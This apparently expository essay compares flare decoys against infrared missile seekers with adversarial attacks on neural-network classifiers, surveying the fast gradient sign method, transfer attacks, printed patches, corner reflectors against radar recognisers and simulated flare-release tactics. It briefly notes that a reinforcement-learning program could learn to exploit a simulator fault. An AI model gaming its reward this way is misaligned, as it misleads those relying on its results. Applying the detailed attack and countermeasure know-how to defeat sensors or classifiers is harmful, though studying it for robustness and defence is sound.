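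The improved filter recovers so much because each change to a message reduces the spammer's gain, so the spammer stops as soon as the message passes, and altered messages end up just inside the threshold. For each message it receives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that one. In the seeker example, altered decoys would cluster just below 1.5, and a rule that also rejected a narrow band of scores there would remove most of them and very few targets. But the spammer in this test assumed that the filter was unaware of the tampering. An opponent who knew about the band would alter the input slightly more to get past it.

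When both sides kept taking turns, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words typical of legitimate mail became suspicious once spammers added them. Spammers then dropped those words, so they became innocent again and were useful to spammers two rounds later. Seeker designers might see something similar if they removed an old rejection rule because nobody was still using the flares it caught.

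In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified version of their game, in which every change either costs one unit or is impossible. Finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message, which neither side knows in practice. In their main model, the two sides instead respond to each other in turn, each fully knowing the other's costs. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features.

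### Many small changes

The spammer in Dalvi's model makes a few changes, starting with those that achieve the most for the money. An attacker on a neural network can change every input at once, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each one. The gradient is a list of the rates at which the score rises as each input rises. Training a network already requires a similar calculation with respect to the network's internal numbers, so the same software can compute the gradient for a picture with little extra computation.

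The simplest case is a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the inputs and the w's are weights. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives 10,000 inputs. If every weight is either +1 or −1, the attacker can raise each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.01, so together they raise it by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The same change to three hand-picked features with weights of the same size raises the score by only 0.03.

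*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and no input changes by more than ε, the score can change by up to ε × m × n. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same.

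Comparing 100 with 0.03 exaggerates the difference, because a sum of 10,000 inputs also varies more without an attack. If the inputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the long sum has a standard deviation of 10 and the short one 0.17. The attack therefore shifts the long sum by 10 standard deviations and the short one by 0.17. In the seeker example, a shift of 2 standard deviations was enough to ruin the threshold. The figures would differ for a real photograph, because neighbouring pixels are not independent.

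If the attacker changed each input by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 1 instead of 100. A recogniser can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still fail against an opponent. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still named 51 per cent correctly, whereas deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large left none correct.

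Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks were close enough to linear for a linear attack to fool them. They changed every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, fooled a wide range of networks.

An opponent in the field can seldom use the method in this form because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an enemy is unlikely to be able to alter every pixel that a distant sensor records. But a few large changes can have the same effect. A patch that covers a hundredth of the picture and changes each of its 100 pixels by 1 moves the linear score by the same 100. The patch is visible, but that matters only if a person is also looking. The attacker also does not always need the real network's gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack made with a stand-in network trained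 on other data was almost as effective.

### Rival explanations

The arithmetic shows that small changes can add up, but not why trained networks give so much weight to things people do not notice. Researchers have offered several explanations, which have different implications for whether an attack built on one network will transfer to another. An army that has never seen the other side's software would have to rely on such transfer.

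Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in neural networks, described them as improbable "pockets" among the possible inputs, which random sampling rarely finds. Many of the altered pictures that fooled one network also fooled networks with a different design, and even networks trained on entirely separate pictures, which suggests that the pockets are not accidents of one training run.

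Goodfellow and colleagues proposed their linear account in place of the pockets. They supported it by showing that a plain linear classifier has the same weakness. One that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent normally and 99 per cent under attack. Later work found gaps in this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, as a picture is changed along a straight line, networks' outputs change less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks which take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, work better than a single step. The extra steps would gain nothing on a truly linear score. The paper also summarises a geometric alternative from 2016, in which the boundary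 between two classes tilts until it lies close to the training pictures in directions where those pictures hardly vary.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) examines the data rather than the networks. In its model, one strong feature matches the true class 95 per cent of the time, and many weak features are each barely related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is right only 51 per cent of the time, but their average is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If an opponent shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class, their average is right only 0.1 per cent of the time, while the strong feature is still right 95 per cent of the time.

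Ordinary training optimises only accuracy on normal inputs, so it favours the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this model, any classifier that is at least 99 per cent accurate on normal inputs is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from the task itself.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such fragile features in real pictures. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a trained network would put it in a randomly chosen wrong class. They then labelled each picture with that wrong class and trained a new network on them. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled throughout. Yet the new network classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered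 photographs correctly, against 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

This also explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn the same fragile features. Network designs that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled more often by the original attacks.

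The likelihood ratio has the same weakness. Neyman and Pearson proved it the best test, but only for the distributions that the engineer starts with. For bell-curve data with independent features, it weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose feature A averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. B then gets 40 times the weight of A. Using both features gives 1.3 per cent errors, but an opponent who can change each feature by 0.2 raises that to 92 per cent, almost entirely through B. A test that used only A would make 16 per cent errors without an opponent and 21 per cent with one.

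Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that fragile features cause every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated attacks that use such features from those that exploit a flaw in one particular network, which they call adversarial bugs. They tested each altered picture on four other networks that differed only in their random starting points. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the changes were very small, and fragile features dominated when they were larger.

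About 95 per cent of ordinary attack pictures kept their false label after the mild flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that are common in training, whereas about 86 per cent of pictures built not to transfer went back to the correct one. A camera on an approaching drone produces similar changes. A painted pattern that relied on a bug would probably stop working during the approach, so a deceiver without access to the network has a second reason, besides transfer, to rely on fragile features instead.

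Other papers examine superposition as a possible cause of this vulnerability. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can nudge many unrelated features that each overlap a little with the one the attacker wants to change. These small effects add up as in the linear account, but across internal features instead of pixels. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the network) reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect in a full-sized image network, and only indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes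 that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connected this work to fragile features. Adversarial training made a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones drop exactly the weak ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the network's task was to reproduce its input, not to classify it.

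Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible pictures a network assigns to each class. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, but the pictures that an ordinary network confidently puts in that class vary in about 3,060, and most of them look like noise to a person. If each class fills nearly the whole space, every picture lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had class regions with fewer dimensions, though even the best had about 250. This is a correlation across networks that also differ in other ways, and Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on the cause.

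### Are hand-built rules safer?

With few features, an attacker has few places to make changes, so the arithmetic above seems to favour the hand-built rule. Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this in classifying handwritten digits. A classifier trained only on the pixels most closely related to the correct label resisted attack without any special training, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less resistant.

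However, vulnerability may depend on how far the opponent can move each feature relative to the gap between its values, rather than on the number of features. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested classifiers with varying numbers of randomly generated features. For one common type, resistance to attack rose steadily with the number of features, and with enough of them these classifiers often outperformed small neural networks. For another type, the result varied erratically. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature stays reliable under attack because its two values are 2 apart and the opponent can move it by only 0.06. Adding a hundred features of the same strength would not make it less reliable.

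That limit on the size of the change exists because an adversarial example, by definition, should still look like the original, but a flare maker has no such limit. The two-band ratio is a strong feature, but decoy makers matched it by building a different decoy. Crawford and colleagues found a similar boundary in networks, where adversarial training protected well against small changes but broke down once the changes were large enough to alter the features the network relied on.

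A rule with few features also ignores almost everything about an object. A seeker that tests only the two-band ratio accepts anything with the right ratio, whatever its shape, size or speed. The set of inputs it accepts is therefore enormous, much as Salvatore and colleagues describe for networks. It is hard to make the hand-built rule fail by slightly changing a real target, but a decoy only has to match a few measurements to be accepted.

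Those few numbers are also easier to discover. Lowd and Meek's result suggests that an attacker can work out a simple classifier efficiently, and a seeker's opponent often knows the physics already. Someone attacking a neural network does not need to know in advance which features it uses, because the gradient of the network or of a substitute model identifies them automatically.

The network's designers cannot list those features either, so they have to attack the network themselves to find out how large a change is needed to fool it.

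## Simulated engagements and digital attacks

Seeker engineers also test their designs by attacking them, and most of the published attacks are computer simulations. Live missile firings are very expensive and the details of real seekers are secret, so researchers build simulated missiles from the open literature and fire them at simulated aircraft. Much of this work comes from Cranfield University, which has a centre at the UK's Defence Academy. The Cranfield work relies on CounterSim, a simulation program from the flare manufacturer Chemring.

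### Flares against two rejection rules

Jackman's doctoral thesis, *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures* (2011), which Chemring funded, modelled shoulder-fired missiles attacking a small fast jet and a large transport aircraft. Each test consisted of 240 launches, from ten distances between 1 and 5.5 kilometres and 24 directions around an aircraft flying straight and level at 1 kilometre altitude. The aircraft counted as having escaped if the missile passed more than 2 metres away. In the tests with flares, the aircraft released them when the missile came within about 1,500 metres.

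Jackman started with two basic seekers, a spin-scan design with the early spinning disc and a con-scan design whose view sweeps in a circle, and then added rules for rejecting flares. One rule was a track-angle bias. When the signal brightens too fast, the seeker briefly stops following it and turns a little further in the direction the aircraft was moving, so that the flare drops out of view. Jackman tried many angles and durations and kept the pair that produced the most hits, which was 1 degree for half a second against the jet and 0.6 degrees for half a second against the slower transport.

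The other rule used two wavelength bands, 4 to 5 micrometres and 2 to 3 micrometres. A hot flare is relatively much brighter in the shorter band, which the model seeker used to suppress the hottest source in its view. The table gives the share of missiles that the aircraft escaped. Jackman tested the transport's front and side flare dispensers separately.

| Model seeker | Jet, no flares | Jet, flares | Transport, no flares | Transport, flares (front / side) |
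|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-scan, no rule | 19% | 100% | 27% | 100% / 100% |
| Con-scan, no rule | 11% | 100% | 5% | 100% / 100% |
| Con-scan, track-angle bias | – | 47% | – | 61% / 48% |
| Spin-scan, two bands | 23% | 38% | 17% | 63% / 45% |
| Con-scan, two bands | 20% | 34% | 9% | 27% / 33% |

Flares always saved the aircraft from a seeker that had no rule for rejecting them. Against the two-band con-scan seeker, the jet escaped about a third of the missiles with flares and a fifth without them, so flares added only 14 percentage points to its chances of escape.

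The two-band rule was always active, and it raised the con-scan seeker's miss rate against a jet that released nothing from 11 to 20 per cent. That is about 22 more misses in 240 launches, mostly at long range against an approaching jet.

The track-angle bias worked only when the aircraft was crossing the missile's line of sight. Seen from directly ahead or behind, a flare separates from the aircraft too slowly for the seeker to lose it by turning. No single setting suited all crossing aircraft either, because a jet approaching at an angle needed a faster turn, which would have carried the seeker too far ahead of jets on other headings.

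Jackman also tested flares with half or a quarter of the usual brightness or burning time. Most of the dimmer flares worked about as well as full-brightness ones, which is unsurprising, since the standard flare was 40 times as bright as the jet. Burning time mattered more, especially for launches from behind, where the jet takes longest to leave the seeker's view.

But in launches from behind against the two-band con-scan seeker, the quarter-brightness flare protected the jet better than the full-brightness one. Jackman attributes this to the rule working on signal strength, with settings that suited the standard flare. Soviet flares beat the AIM-9M in a similar way. Jackman left flares with different rise times to future work, and so did not test the track-angle bias against the decoy most likely to defeat its trigger.

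### When to release the flares

In a second set of runs, Jackman released flares at every half-second of the engagement, at distances of 2, 3 and 4 kilometres. Against the con-scan seeker with a track-angle bias, flares released between half a second before the missile's launch and one second after it saved the jet from every direction tested. When the jet was crossing, later flares usually failed.

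This window exists partly because Jackman set the rule to become active only after launch in these runs, so flares released earlier never triggered it. In another test, the rule was active from the moment the gunner freed the seeker to track, and flares released in the first two seconds gave the jet a 45 to 100 per cent chance of escape.

Early release also worked well against the two-band spin-scan seeker, though less reliably for the transport. Jackman suggests that flares seen while the missile is still slow disrupt its estimate of the closing speed, which it needs to steer. The two-band con-scan seeker was harder to beat. For the jet, the best release time depended on the direction of launch, and for launches from behind at 3 and 4 kilometres it was about seven seconds before impact. For the transport at 4 kilometres, no release time gave even a 50 per cent chance of escape from most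 directions.

A crew seldom knows when someone on the ground is about to fire, so to use the early window it must release flares before there is any sign of a missile. Jackman calculates that two flares every two seconds would protect an aircraft in most of the situations modelled. A transport with 300 flares could keep this up for five minutes, which might cover a landing but not a long flight over hostile ground.

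The timing runs left out noise and the air's absorption of infrared. These omissions favour the seeker, so the real window may be longer. Small differences between directions probably mean little. Two missiles launched from 5.5 kilometres, one from 30 degrees to the left of the jet's tail and the other from 30 degrees to the right, should have had the same result, but one hit and the other missed. Jackman attributes such asymmetries to the direction in which the model's disc spins.

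### A seeker with an ultraviolet guard band

Glover, Richardson and Barlow, in *Modelling Fast Jet Infrared Countermeasures*, used the same program to study a more advanced seeker. It sweeps a small spot over the scene in a rosette of petal-shaped loops and builds up a coarse picture in both infrared and ultraviolet, the second of which is called a guard band. It treats a source that appears in both bands as a flare and one that appears only in infrared as an aircraft.

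The target was an F/A-18 fighter flying at 200 metres per second. Each test had 924 launches, one for every combination of 11 altitudes, 7 directions and 12 distances. Glover and colleagues ran seven trials, most with several versions, and the table gives the final version of each. "Spectral flare" here means a flare that emits infrared but no ultraviolet.

| Trial | What the aircraft did | Missiles escaped |
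|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 29.98% |
| 2 | One standard flare | 50.00% |
| 3 | One spectral flare | 72.08% |
| 4 | One spectral flare, released later | 96.97% (invalid) |
| 5 | One spectral flare and a steep climb | 97.40% |
| 6 | Two spectral flares, one igniting three seconds late, and a steep climb | 98.91% |
| 7 | Five standard flares, 0.3 seconds apart | 97.19% |

In the fourth trial, Glover and colleagues cut the range of the aircraft's missile warning system from 6 kilometres to 3, so that the aircraft released its flare later. They rejected the result because the program did not model the blind zone that a less sensitive warning system would have.

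Glover and colleagues' first spectral flare raised the escape rate only to 55 per cent, because it burned out before the aircraft had left the seeker's view. A brighter flare that stayed effective for longer raised the rate to 72 per cent. It still failed against missiles approaching from directly behind, where the flare and aircraft stay in line, so the researchers made the aircraft climb. The escape rate was then 88 per cent with a 30-degree climb, 92 per cent at 45 degrees and 97 per cent at 60 degrees.

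Releasing a second spectral flare one second after the first could do harm, because the seeker moved to the second flare, which was closer to the aircraft, and so kept the aircraft in view. Glover and colleagues call this the follow effect. Releasing both flares at once, but igniting one three seconds late, raised the escape rate from 85 to 98 per cent without any climb. A steady stream of fresh flares may therefore work well against a seeker that rejects decoys by their motion but poorly against this one.

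The most surprising result was that a single standard flare raised the escape rate by 20 points. The flare emits ultraviolet light, so the guard band should have made it almost useless. For a moment after release, however, the flare and the aircraft were too close together for the seeker to separate. It registered a single source with an ultraviolet signal, classed it as a decoy and lost the aircraft along with the flare. Five flares in quick succession prolonged this "masking" until the aircraft had left the seeker's view.

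Masking makes the seeker reject the aircraft as a target, whereas a decoy normally works by being accepted as one. A patch on a truck works much like masking, by causing a learned detector to miss the truck.

But the size of the masking effect is uncertain, because the CounterSim software calculates the glow of a flare's tail from its temperature alone. The simulated tail loses its ultraviolet signal as it cools, whereas burning by-products in a real tail keep emitting ultraviolet. The tail of a bright simulated flare therefore lured the seeker for a reason that doesn't apply to real flares. Glover and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dimmer flare. A 2018 Cranfield thesis by Skewes had instead cut the burning pellet's life to 0.02 seconds, which reduced the flare to a point with no tail and removed much of what produces masking. Skewes and two other studies of this kind of seeker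 concluded that standard flares do not protect a transport aircraft. The disagreement may be due as much to the modellers' different workarounds as to the difference in aircraft.

The result for the climb is also limited because the model missile had no rule based on motion, and Glover and colleagues recommend testing their techniques against one that does. They had also adjusted the climb angle, the number of flares and the ignition delay to suit one missile, so the scores above 97 per cent are probably higher than the same techniques would achieve against a missile the defender had not modelled.

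### Imaging seekers that nobody had to hand

The problem is worse for imaging seekers, which form a detailed picture. *Modeling countermeasures to imaging infrared seekers* (Cox, Batten and colleagues, 2004) describes Fly-In, a model that the UK government's defence laboratory, Dstl, developed to try out countermeasures before testing them on substitute seekers. Missiles with imaging seekers were appearing faster, and in more countries independently, than the first heat-seeking missiles had, partly because of fast processors and civilian demand for thermal cameras. The threat was so new that Dstl had no actual example to study.

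Cox and colleagues therefore checked the parts of the model that they could. They measured how flares look in several infrared bands and how lasers affect the optics and detector of a substitute seeker. They used older models, already tested in trials, for the aircraft's heat signature and the missile's flight.

The remaining component is the software that decides which part of the picture is the aircraft. It matters most for the initial results, which were that countermeasures already in use or in development could be very effective against imaging seekers because they defeated the image processing. If the enemy's software differs from Dstl's version of it, that conclusion could change even if every measurement of flares and lasers is right.

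### Networks trained to reject flares

Simulators can also produce many labelled images, and Chinese researchers have used such images to train programs that tell aircraft from flares. In *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023), Yang and colleagues cut each bright region out of a simulated infrared image and scaled it to 64 by 64 pixels. A small network extracted features from the region, and a probability model used them to classify it as an aircraft or a decoy.

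The training pictures came from simulated launches at 6,000 metres, with 12 decoy releases half a second apart. The test pictures came from launches at 7,000 metres, with two or four decoys released every 0.4 or 0.7 seconds while the target flew straight, turned left or "jumped". Yang and colleagues report a recognition rate of 94.17 per cent over 24,465 test pictures. The rate never fell below 91 per cent across 32 combinations of angle, manoeuvre and release pattern.

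The headline figure may be slightly too high. Yang and colleagues divide the number of aircraft recognised, 23,589, by the number of aircraft plus the number of decoys mistaken for aircraft. But they write that the 23,589 includes 584 false alarms. Removing these from the numerator would lower the rate to 91.8 per cent.

The 6 per cent error rate is also hard to compare with the Cranfield results, because Yang and colleagues counted pictures and Jackman counted missiles that missed. The simulated camera took 100 pictures a second, so the rate amounts to about six errors a second, and their effect depends on when they occur. Some came in the first dozen pictures of launches from the side, when the aircraft was too far away to have a clear shape. Others came at close range, where trailing decoys began to resemble an aircraft and caused false alarms. A missile has several seconds to recover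 from an error at 7 kilometres, but perhaps no time just before impact.

Yang and colleagues tested the classifier on distances and release patterns that were new to it, but they describe no test with a type of flare missing from the training images. All the test decoys were point sources, and a cloud of smouldering foil would have been a harder and more informative test. Yang and colleagues recommend adding more training samples.

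Newer work follows the same pattern. In *Anti-interference recognition method of aerial infrared target*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022) reached 94 per cent with a method that also uses how features change over time, 3 points better than a version that ignores time. In *Dual-IRDet*, Luo, Ruan and Li (2026) trained a network on simulated images in two infrared bands and reached 81.8 per cent, 3.3 points better than YOLOv7, a standard detector. The two papers used different sets of images, so their scores don't show which method is better.

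*Intelligent Dual-Branch Anti-Jamming Recognition Model Based on Spatial-Temporal-Spectral Features* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a seeker designed to record many narrow infrared bands. When the seeker views the aircraft from well to one side of the tail, the spectra of aircraft and flare differ strongly, and a network separates them using spectral, spatial and timing information from a sequence of images. Close to the tail, the spectra are similar, so a second network combines motion, brightness and the ratio between bands, which engineers have used in written rules for decades. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent at long range, on synthetic data and data from simulated experiments.

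A decoy maker can probably guess what the second network measures, as with a written rule, but cannot tell how it weighs the measurements against each other. The abstracts of these newer papers do not mention unfamiliar decoys, so it is still unclear whether a trained flare rejecter would cope better than the AIM-9M did with a flare that its designers had never seen.

Radar researchers have trained networks for a similar job, spotting false targets that a jammer inserts into a SAR image. *基于散射特征增强的轻量化虚假目标欺骗干扰判别网络*, a Chinese paper, reports that eight such networks scored between 80 and 90 per cent with the heaviest noise and between 96 and 98 per cent with the lightest. Noise is a fair test of a radar, but false targets that an opponent designs to pass the network would be a harder test.

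### How much an attacker needs to know

Attacks on machine-learning recognisers are easier to study than attacks on seekers, because a researcher can train the network under attack and inspect its internals. An enemy cannot do this, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much less effective attacks become when the attacker knows less about the network.

A simple network trained to classify the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10 labelled 73 per cent correctly. It was then attacked five times with the fast gradient sign method. In all but the white-box case, the attack had to transfer from a stand-in network.

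| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained parameters | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the attacker with no knowledge made the network nearly useless, since guessing would score 10 per cent. An attacker with full knowledge lowered its accuracy by only another 10 points. When the attacker with no knowledge also had to train the stand-in on blurred pictures, as if from a poorer camera, the network's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent.

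Not knowing the target is a bigger handicap for a flare maker than for someone attacking a neural network, who can learn a good deal from any similar network. In Jackman's simulations, standard flares always saved the jet from a one-band seeker with no flare-rejection rule, but saved it from two-band seekers less than 40 per cent of the time. To do better, the maker would have to know which bands matter.

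But this experiment favors the attacker in other ways. The victim was a weak network, the attacker could alter every pixel of the picture, and the stand-in was always fairly similar to the victim. An attack built on a stand-in trained on satellite photographs might transfer badly to a network that processes drone video, and blurring represents only a small part of such a difference. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the experiment on the models it uses.

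They also tested patches, which are closer to something an army could use. They had full knowledge of three detectors for overhead images, and they designed the patches to be printable and to tolerate changes in size. Inserted digitally, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three detectors. The printed patches were much less effective.

### Radar images

Researchers have published many attacks on neural networks that recognise vehicles in SAR images. The early ones changed the pixels of the finished image, which an enemy could do only from inside the computer network that carries it. From about 2022, some researchers used only changes that an object on the ground could cause. The usual object is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source. Zhang and colleagues note that one about 30 centimetres wide can have a radar cross-section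 of 500 square metres, enough to obscure what is near it.

Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 57 per cent on the wide scenes, which were built around vehicle images from the public MSTAR collection. When they added a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles, its score recovered to 56 per cent, and they concluded that hiding vehicles in this way is a poor tactic.

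That conclusion holds for a reflector placed where the network learned to expect it. A deceiver who knows the network could search for better positions, as Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) did in simulation in *SAIPAS*. Earlier attacks assumed that the deceiver knows the radar's direction and can aim the reflectors straight at it, but an army on the ground rarely knows the direction of a passing satellite or aircraft. *SAIPAS* calculated each reflector's echo from many directions, processed it with the same steps a radar uses to form an image, and searched for positions and orientations that would fool the network over the whole range of directions. With four reflectors and full access to the network, the attack succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time.

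It is unclear whether such a recogniser would recover after retraining, as RAND's did, because the deceiver can move the reflectors afterwards. Lemeire and colleagues point out that all the results in this field come from simulation, and that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR target recognition.

Lemeire and colleagues also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether an attack needs to be subtle. They argue that it has little need to be, because people find SAR images hard to read and the radar's owner must therefore rely on software. Zhang and colleagues reply, in effect, that simple software can find bright spots without machine learning. A cluster of bright spots suggests that something man-made is there, and may lead an army to send a drone with a camera or ask an analyst to look. Four reflectors stand out far more in a desert than in an industrial town, where there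 are many other bright objects.

A transmitter that copies the radar's pulses could avoid the difficulty by inserting false objects anywhere in the image, though this requires tracking the radar accurately. Zhang and colleagues point out that the false objects would deceive people as well as software, so a deceiver who could insert them would gain nothing by aiming only at the network.

Another kind of attack exploits the ground around the vehicle. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai used heat maps to show which parts of a SAR image most influenced a network's answer. In their examples, the network relied more on the background than on the vehicle, a bias that earlier studies had also found. A rejection rule, by contrast, at least measures something about the object the missile is tracking.

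Their attack warps the image by moving nine points, and the image between them stretches to follow. The central point, over the vehicle, may move only slightly, while the other eight, in the surrounding ground, may move further. The attack shifts the points in the directions that most increase the network's error. Across eight networks, all at least 96 per cent accurate on unaltered images, it changed the answer in 78.6 per cent of cases on average. Eight rival attacks averaged between 69.6 and 74.1 per cent.

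Zhang, Qin and colleagues also tested three defences on one of the networks, against which the attack had succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time. Adding random noise and compressing the image lowered that rate by about 2 and 3 percentage points. Adversarial training lowered it to 63 per cent. In every case the attacker had full access to the network.

No army can stretch the ground, and the paper concedes that carrying out the attack physically "remains challenging", though it suggests that a deceptive jammer might do it one day. The networks' reliance on background may be the more useful finding. Zhang, Qin and colleagues divided the MSTAR images at random into training and test sets, so similar views of the same vehicle on the same ground probably ended up in both. A network could then score well partly by recognising the ground, and it might fail on the same vehicle in another field even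 without an attack. The high accuracy that makes these networks look ready for use would not reveal this weakness.

### Patches that give themselves away

Hiding an object from one program may make it easier for another to find. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in pictures taken by drones. Many of the patches fooled the detector, but they were on average 24 per cent easier to detect than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. The transparency of the patches strongly affected how well they worked, so a deceiver cannot simply fade a patch until nobody notices it.

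Flares have the same problem, since the heat and quick ignition that help them draw a seeker away also make them easy to recognise. Jackman's track-angle bias exploits this by using the jump in brightness as the signal for the seeker to look elsewhere. A detector trained on patches could similarly mark any place where someone has tried to hide something.

A flare can work even when it is recognisable as a decoy, because it has to work for only a few seconds. In Glover's masking trials the seeker correctly identified the flares, but the aircraft still escaped because the seeker could not separate it from them in time. A patch on a parked truck may have to work for weeks while successive aircraft photograph the same field, and anyone who suspects a patch can search the old pictures again. Being conspicuous is therefore a much greater disadvantage for a patch than for a flare.

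The deceiver can also lay patches where there is nothing to hide. If the other side treats every patch as a sign of a vehicle, each false one uses up a drone flight or an analyst's time. Printed patterns are cheap compared with dummy vehicles, so this could be worthwhile even if the patches hide nothing.

### The opponent inside the model

Flare researchers and network researchers have to make assumptions about different parts of an engagement. Jackman and Glover could set a flare's temperature, size and burning time, but had to invent the missile's logic. Jackman doubts that a real two-band seeker would work like the con-scan version in the thesis. Lemeire and colleagues knew the network exactly, but had to calculate how the radar, the reflectors and the ground would behave.

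Checking one simulation against another does little to settle such guesses. Glover and colleagues tested their model by comparing its escape rate without flares, 30 per cent, with the 25 per cent from an earlier Cranfield study. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but less so about real missiles, because the same research group built both models from open sources.

Errors in a simulation are more dangerous when a program uses it to search for tactics. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Decision-Making for Infrared Decoy Deployment* (Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to decide how an aircraft should release its flares in a simulated engagement. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Such a program can find sequences that no engineer would think of, but it can also learn to exploit a fault in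 the simulator. Glover and colleagues noticed that their bright flare was defeating the guard band for the wrong reason and corrected the problem. A program rewarded only for escapes would have had no reason to stop using that flare.

The simulated opponents also did not adapt, except for RAND's retrained detector, which faced an attacker that did not change. Glover's missile followed the same rules in the seventh trial as in the first, and the SAR networks did not change while the attackers looked for weaknesses. An engineer who learned of the masking trick could, for example, program the seeker to keep turning at its last rate when an ultraviolet signal appears, instead of dropping the target. Five standard flares might then protect an aircraft much less than 97 per cent of the time.

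Jackman recommended getting better data on aircraft and flares, then running simulations with real seeker hardware connected to the computer, and finally holding live trials.

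## Trials with real hardware: captured missiles, foreign flares and printed patterns

### American missiles and Soviet flares

In 1987 the US Air Force tested American and Soviet flares against the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder designed to reject flares. The missile ignored the American flares and kept tracking the aircraft, but it followed the Soviet ones.

Jack Manclark, later the Air Force's director of test and evaluation, told the story. From 1985 to 1987 he oversaw Constant Peg, a secret programme in which, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explains, American fighter pilots practised in Nevada against real Soviet-built MiGs. According to Manclark, the CIA gave the unit a flare dispenser from a Su-25 attack aircraft shot down in Afghanistan, and the mechanics had it working on a MiG-21 four hours later. The journalist Bill Sweetman published the account in Aviation Week in 2012. *Personal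 account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) quotes the part about the missile. A flight-simulator forum thread (Avimimus, 2015) also reproduces the part about the dispenser.

Manclark explained, "We had designed it to reject American flares." Soviet flares differed in burn time, brightness and how they separated from the aircraft. He said they were also dirty, and no two looked the same.

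A learned classifier fails in the same way when it meets inputs unlike its training data. Engineers wrote the AIM-9P's rule by hand, but they derived only part of it from physics. Physics was enough to show that flares brighten faster than engines, or fall behind faster, but the engineers needed measurements of flares to decide exactly where to put the limit. They evidently relied on measurements of American flares. Those flares were in effect the missile's training set, and the Soviet flares were out of distribution, much as a Jeep in the desert was for the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested.

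The irregularity of the Soviet flares may also have helped them deceive seekers, even if it came from careless manufacture rather than design. The theoretical seeker described earlier rejects every object that scores above 1.5. If decoy scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, it accepts 6.7 per cent of the decoys. If the average is the same but the standard deviation is 2, it accepts 23 per cent. A crew that releases four of the more variable decoys has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one past the seeker, against 24 per cent with four of the more uniform ones, provided that each flare varies independently of the others.

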